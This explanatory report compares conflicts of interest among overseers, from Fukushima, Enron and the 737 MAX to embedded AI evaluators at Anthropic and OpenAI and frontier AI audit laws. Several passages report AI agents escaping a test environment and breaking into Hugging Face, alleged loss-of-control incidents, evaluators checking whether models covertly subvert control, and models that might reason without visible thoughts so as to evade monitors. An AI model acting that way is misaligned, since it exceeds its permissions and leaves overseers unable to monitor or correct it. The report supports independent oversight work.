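In 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator still belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two during their careers. After the Fukushima accident, an inquiry commissioned by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the plant's owner. It found that the regulators and Tepco had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at the plant. Tepco did not fix the problem, and the regulators did not require it to.

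Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in 2012. The prime minister appoints its commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the Authority refused a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. That refusal is better evidence of independence than approvals alone would be, though it doesn't prove good judgement.

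A company can also get an individual critic removed. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001, nine months before Enron went bankrupt.

### Money

Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that draws on other industries' experience. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron's managers, and its auditors had to judge work that its consultants had helped design.

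The *Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002* banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. A compulsory levy on listed companies pays for the PCAOB, so audit firms cannot cut off its funding. The firms still depend on their clients, and Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised the firms for box-ticking.

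Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and usually the borrower pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Who paid the agencies doesn't explain all of the bad ratings, because many investors also misjudged these securities with their own money at stake.

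Two studies summarised in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) give better evidence about payment. One found that a credit rating agency's internal monitoring team made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with customers. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to securities, but the final law only required a study of the idea, and regulators did not adopt it.

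An overseer's independence depends less on where its money comes from than on who controls that money. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, but a plant owner cannot withhold the fee or choose a different regulator, whereas an auditor's client can switch to another auditor.

### Information and expertise

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers certify designs on its behalf because they know the aircraft best and the agency could not afford enough engineers to replace them. Brundage and colleagues report that by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA felt undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

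An overseer also needs companies to have a duty to disclose bad news without being asked. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight-control software activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Congressional investigators found that several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew of the test but did not tell the agency. The FAA could have demanded the result if it had known about the test.

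When Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020, it kept delegation but limited it for safety-critical features. The FAA must now approve each new employee a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and the law protects whistleblowers better. This is a reasonable compromise, though these employees still depend on the company for pay and promotion.

An overseer without its own experts may borrow the industry's arguments. The Japanese inquiry found that a government safety commission had once asked power companies to write its explanation of why they did not need to prepare for a long loss of power. In 2014 Japan merged a body of technical specialists into the new Authority so that the Authority could do more of its own analysis.

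### Publication and the power to stop

In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill up to 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in a 1957 study. The AEC withheld the new estimate until 1973. It had reason to think the scenario extremely unlikely, but it could have published that argument along with the estimate.

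A company's right to veto publication, such as the one Anthropic had over METR's review, can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who knows about the veto may soften criticism in advance. If a company did block a review, readers would never learn that it existed.

The FAA's response to the first 737 MAX crash shows that an overseer with the power to stop an activity may not use it. In December 2018 the agency estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so. A rule that grounded the fleet automatically above a set level of risk would have made inaction harder.

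In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethical review of military AI achieves little unless reviewers can block a project. Companies can point to the review as proof of responsibility and carry on as before, while a company that holds back voluntarily loses business to one that doesn't. They propose vetoes with preset triggers and a right of appeal. The argument is plausible, but they assume in their mathematical model that a veto is fully enforceable, so the model can't show that real vetoes would work.

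### The Gujarat experiment

Even when an inquiry into a disaster finds that an overseer had a conflict of interest, it can't show what would have happened without one. Duflo and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor who visited three times a year and reported to the regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

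The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random |
| Payment | By the factory, about 24,000 rupees | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
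| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges did the repeat checks by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Near the end of the second year, they also checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance.

Auditors under the old system reported largely fictional results. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, whereas the colleges found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% in that band.

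Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

Factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect is less certain than the effect on honesty because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme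 readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

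Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that over a longer period the checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither factories nor officials can choose them.

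### From 473 factories to a handful of AI companies

A central pool of money would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least ten clients to meet the stricter limit and seven to meet the looser one. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for an audit. If developers paid into a pool that someone else controlled, an auditor could work for as few as three of them without depending on any one for its fees.

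Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive works for ordinary claims, but an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat study, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

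Random assignment is harder in AI because there are so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas perhaps a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. But a random choice among even three qualified organisations would stop a developer from picking the most lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and AI auditors would need that time.

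Repeat checks depend on there being a right answer. Two competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney, but AI evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model, even if both are competent, because one let it use more computing power. Paying evaluators to agree could therefore teach them all to make the same mistake. Repeat checks would work better for factual questions, such as whether a developer applied a safeguard to every version of its model.

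Gujarat's factories also knew that their regulator would act on a bad report. AI audit laws are only now appearing, and evaluators work with developers mostly by agreement. An honest audit that leads to no penalty might change little, although it could still warn customers and investors.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2026

The NRC was long a model of an independent safety regulator, but it is now much less independent. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. According to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. At a meeting that summer, Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, told officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power,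 so Cohen was describing much the same arrangement that Congress ended in 1974.

The law protecting commissioners from dismissal has since lost most of its force. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* points out that dozens of agencies have similar protections. The law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* lists the NRC among the agencies structured like the FTC.

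The majority objected to officials who make and enforce binding rules but cannot be removed by the president, and the NRC makes and enforces such rules. DLA Piper (2026) reports that in a separate case the Court voted five to four to exempt the Federal Reserve, on the ground that it does not exercise executive power. That reasoning would hardly apply to a nuclear regulator. An NRC commissioner dismissed today for an unwelcome safety decision would probably have no remedy.

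The administration is also changing how the NRC checks plants and its own work:

- The NRC proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, though not the inspectors based at each plant, as Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency*.
- Since October 2026, companies seeking a commercial reactor licence have been able to reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. The NRC promises to review each application independently, but opponents told it that some of the data could be classified, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.
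- A rule published on 17 November would narrow the work of the NRC's expert safety committee, which has advised on reactors since the 1950s. The committee would lose its right to propose new rules and get a reply within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.
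- The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut the money for the agency's own inspector general by 24%, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

Expertise has declined too. The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to official figures in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the changes. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that many of those who left were senior specialists. But nearly all the departures were resignations or retirements, and most people government auditors consulted were not worried about safety. The NRC also approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule.

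That approval shows that the NRC can work fast, but not that it is still independent, because a compliant reviewer could also approve a sound design quickly. A better test would be whether the NRC refuses or delays a project that the White House wants. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy while calling for faster decisions.

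### What independence costs

People who have never worked in an industry may not know where its problems are. Long bans on moving between companies and overseers protect against favouritism, but they also exclude many of the best-qualified people, especially in a field as small as frontier AI safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. The lead auditor would still have to know enough to notice if a subcontractor left something out.

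Independent checking takes time. The Tsuruga review lasted nine years, partly because the owner had altered geological records. The NRC took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, even after hiring heavily to prepare for new applications. Delay can cause deaths, for example if a coal plant keeps running while a reactor waits for approval. An overseer may give the harm from delay too little weight, because the public will blame it for an accident but rarely for a delayed benefit.

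An overseer whom nobody can dismiss may also pursue its own aims rather than the voters'. This concern was central to the reasoning of the Supreme Court's majority, which argued that officials remain accountable to the public only if an elected president can remove them. It added that agencies independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress. Both points have some merit, but a president who can dismiss a safety regulator for an inconvenient finding can also hide that finding from voters.

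One way to reduce the conflict is to let elected politicians set the limit and have an independent body decide only whether each case meets it. British embryo research works roughly this way. The regulator would prefer a longer limit but has to enforce the one Parliament chose.

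## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Gujarat's regulator stopped factories from choosing their own auditors, but frontier AI developers still choose their evaluators and negotiate terms with each one separately. For several years, evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests including hacking, deception and laboratory planning. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow *embedded evaluation*, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company and use some of its internal tools and records.

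### From selection to publication

The company first selects an evaluator, and it may also vet the individuals. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed that OpenAI must approve each person it sends to work inside the company and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The company and the evaluator then agree on the questions, the dates and the confidentiality rules. The Indian Express reports that Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

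Evaluators' access varies a great deal. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw *chains of thought*, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. Evaluators usually run their own tests and study records of what the models did during training or everyday use.

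The company then reads a draft, comments on it and asks for redactions. For the early-2026 report, METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts could be published, and METR wrote the public version. An evaluator can also check what a company removes from its own publications. METR (2026) read Anthropic's full report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Evaluators can still publish unfavorable findings under these arrangements. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

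An inquiry last summer showed how a company can influence a report without vetoing it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

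OpenAI redacted non-public information from the evaluators' report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that they worried developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting.

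### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed more thorough checks, which they call *frontier AI auditing*. An auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

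The auditor would examine the whole company as well as its products. The Hugging Face break-in six months later showed the need for this, because an auditor who had tested only OpenAI's public chatbot could not have learned how well the company contained its agents.

Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels* to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader could conclude |
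|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has the stated properties, if that information is right |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's word | The company as a whole appears to manage its risks as it claims |
| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with much less room for error or omission |
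| 4 | Can rule out significant deception | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything important |

They equate level 1 with the best current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general. They recommend that the leading companies reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, for example, an auditor would probably have to confirm that the company had no secret training runs, which is much harder than testing a model the company hands over.

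Each audit finding would also list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when one stopped being true, for instance because the company had retrained the model. This rule makes sense for products that change every few months, but a company would need continuous monitoring to keep its audit valid.

To limit conflicts of interest, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between a company and an audit firm. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A new body modelled on America's overseer of financial auditors could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of the people who wrote the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably all get more work if companies adopted it. This is a good reason for somebody else to write the accreditation rules, though it doesn't make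 the proposal wrong.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published *AEF-1*, a standard on the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This disclosure helps readers spot conflicts of interest, but someone must still decide which conflicts are serious enough to disqualify an evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

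### Who controls the text

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The accord included independent evaluation as one of its four measures but did not specify how evaluators should work.

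Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the companies had discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

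Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides knew each other better. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

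The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a few outside evaluators work with several competing companies. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company found a way to make a model reason without writing its thoughts down. Competitors would want to know how, and evaluators would need to know too, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving. A rule that protects all valuable secrets could therefore remove the most important finding from a report.

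In September, evaluators issued a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. NDTV published Reuters' account of the three tiers of access Anthropic is developing.

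| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

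This is a clear improvement on METR's review of the August risk report, over which Anthropic held a veto that it did not use. The main gap is model architecture, where the same details can be both secret and relevant to safety. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had withheld something relevant, but readers would have to guess how much it mattered.

Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish its findings, whereas by law a bank cannot remove its inspectors and their agency can order it to change its conduct.

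SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish its review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period is understandable, but it gives SecureBio a reason to be gentle, because Anthropic will use this review to judge SecureBio. Anthropic could avoid this problem by promising in advance to publish the review whatever it concludes.

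### A paid evaluator

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Its staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly. It said in the announcement that the money should come from a pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet.

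Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could cost it evaluation fees and embarrass a supplier its consultants depend on. Enron's auditor was in a similar position when it sold Enron consulting as well as audits. In Accenture's favour, a large customer has an interest in learning about faults, and the firm could survive losing this contract more easily than a small nonprofit could. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

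The deal with Accenture looks odd because Accenture would fail the funding requirement in Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, which means, for example, that they hold no shares in it and receive no funding from it.

Anthropic is right that pooled funding would be better, and companies could start it without waiting for a government. Anthropic and one rival could each put $100 million a year into a fund whose independent trustees chose the evaluators. The companies would have to commit the money for several years. Otherwise, they could pressure the trustees by threatening to withdraw it.

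### What OpenAI promised and signed

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the company published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about management, because nobody can exploit it.

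OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
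- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also expects METR to test its monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks, from early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside the models. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

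Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

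Under its deal with Apollo, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may question and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell its readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

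Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

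In early December the disagreement with Apollo became public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", in the wording of EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing talks. Chen said evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitoring tools and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side named a request OpenAI had refused.

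OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, so the dispute may partly be about timing. But one claim Apollo is supposed to check is that models have not tried to subvert control while OpenAI used them internally, and even complete records of a training run cannot show that. Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If so, the absence of a bad finding would not mean that Apollo had confirmed the claim.

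### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were all safety researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the violations included work involving an outside evaluator.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.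 Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a fuller account that OpenAI gave on 9 October. OpenAI said an investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. It insisted that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside evaluators.

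Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company may dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even when an evaluator is involved. But under either account, other employees would be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, especially if they don't know what they may share. Written rules would help. OpenAI's list of approved contacts gives the employees on it clear permission to talk, but it also lets the company know who talked, which could deter anyone with unwelcome information.

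### How independent the evaluators are

The table compares three of the arrangements by the main parts of independence.

| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic chose it | Anthropic chose it | OpenAI chose it and approves each person |
| Money | No funding from Anthropic, under its criteria | Anthropic pays | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
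| Information | Close to that of internal risk staff | Not settled in October | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | No veto, limited redactions | Not settled in October | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to stop | None | None | None |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic and a narrower one at OpenAI, where its work centres on a single training run. Since the evaluator is the same, the difference must come from what each company was willing to accept. Apollo's position resembles Transluce's, but Apollo has more people and time, and its interviews are tightly controlled. SecureBio's position is weaker than METR's on both information and publication.

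The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is serious because those are often a company's most capable models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. That committee can hold back a release, so Transluce comes closer than the other evaluators to being able to stop one. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, and the public would not see what Transluce told it.

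All the evaluators also depend on the companies for their next invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's admission supports this. Evaluators would face less pressure if they had a right to return on fixed dates that the company could not cancel after a critical report.

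### Six people and a large laboratory

Three researchers carried out the Hugging Face inquiry, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

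Apollo's six people cannot audit everything a frontier developer does. Three people spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in, or 18 person-days. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has had 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Investigating all of them at that rate would take 1,440 person-days, while the team has about 520 in four months. Most incidents are probably simpler than the break-in, but Apollo also has to run its own tests, and new incidents may occur in the meantime.

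Evaluators may not have to read every transcript. Six evaluators each reading 100 transcripts a day could read 3,000 in five days. If they found no misbehaviour, the rule of three would put its rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. That holds only if they sample at random from all the transcripts and recognise misbehaviour when they see it. If the company picks the transcripts, reading ten times as many would not make the estimate reliable. The gaps in the Hugging Face data were also a problem of access, and more researchers could not have filled them without the missing transcripts.

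Interviews are valuable for a similar reason. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If evaluators can talk to staff, one engineer who mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week can save them months of searching. METR argued in October that evaluators running independent experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

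Depth of access matters more than headcount at first, because a small team with good access can at least choose where to look. Once access is good, headcount becomes more important, especially for finding rare or deliberately hidden behaviour that a random sample would miss. A small team also has to leave many questions unexamined, and readers need to know which ones. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

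## Public regulators and audit laws for frontier AI

Embedded evaluators work by invitation and can only describe a dangerous model. A public regulator can be given powers they lack, to demand information that a company would rather keep, hold every company to the same standard, punish violations and stop a release. Rost uses a test of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens that requires most of these powers. Under this test, an overseer must be able to see what the overseen party does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences.

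The EU comes closest to having all four powers over frontier AI. American states have some of them, and the main federal arrangement is voluntary. The New York entries in the table draw on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | The six companies that signed |
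| What they must show | That they have assessed and reduced serious risks | A published safety framework that they follow | A published safety framework | Internal controls that work as intended |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | The state's attorney general | State officials | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | None |
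| After a breach | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No legal penalty |

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, ask for a model's source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores these requests or gives misleading answers can face a fine.

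The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Developers don't need its permission to release a model, so it will usually be dealing with one that people already use. It can get a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable because there are so few evaluators, but a company could offer unattractive terms, find nobody and still comply. It would only have to allow for the extra uncertainty when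 it judged the risk.

The AI Office both supervises AI developers and promotes European AI research and industry, as the old US Atomic Energy Commission regulated and promoted nuclear power. The conflict between these jobs is milder for the Office, since most of the frontier developers it supervises are American.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53 lets each company decide what its safety framework contains. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, a 2025 draft of the bill did not prescribe particular standards for companies' safety plans. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own promises, so a developer that promises little is unlikely to be punished. Publishing the frameworks still helps, because critics can compare companies and notice when one of them weakens its framework.

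Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the California Legislature, these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from looking for patterns in the reports.

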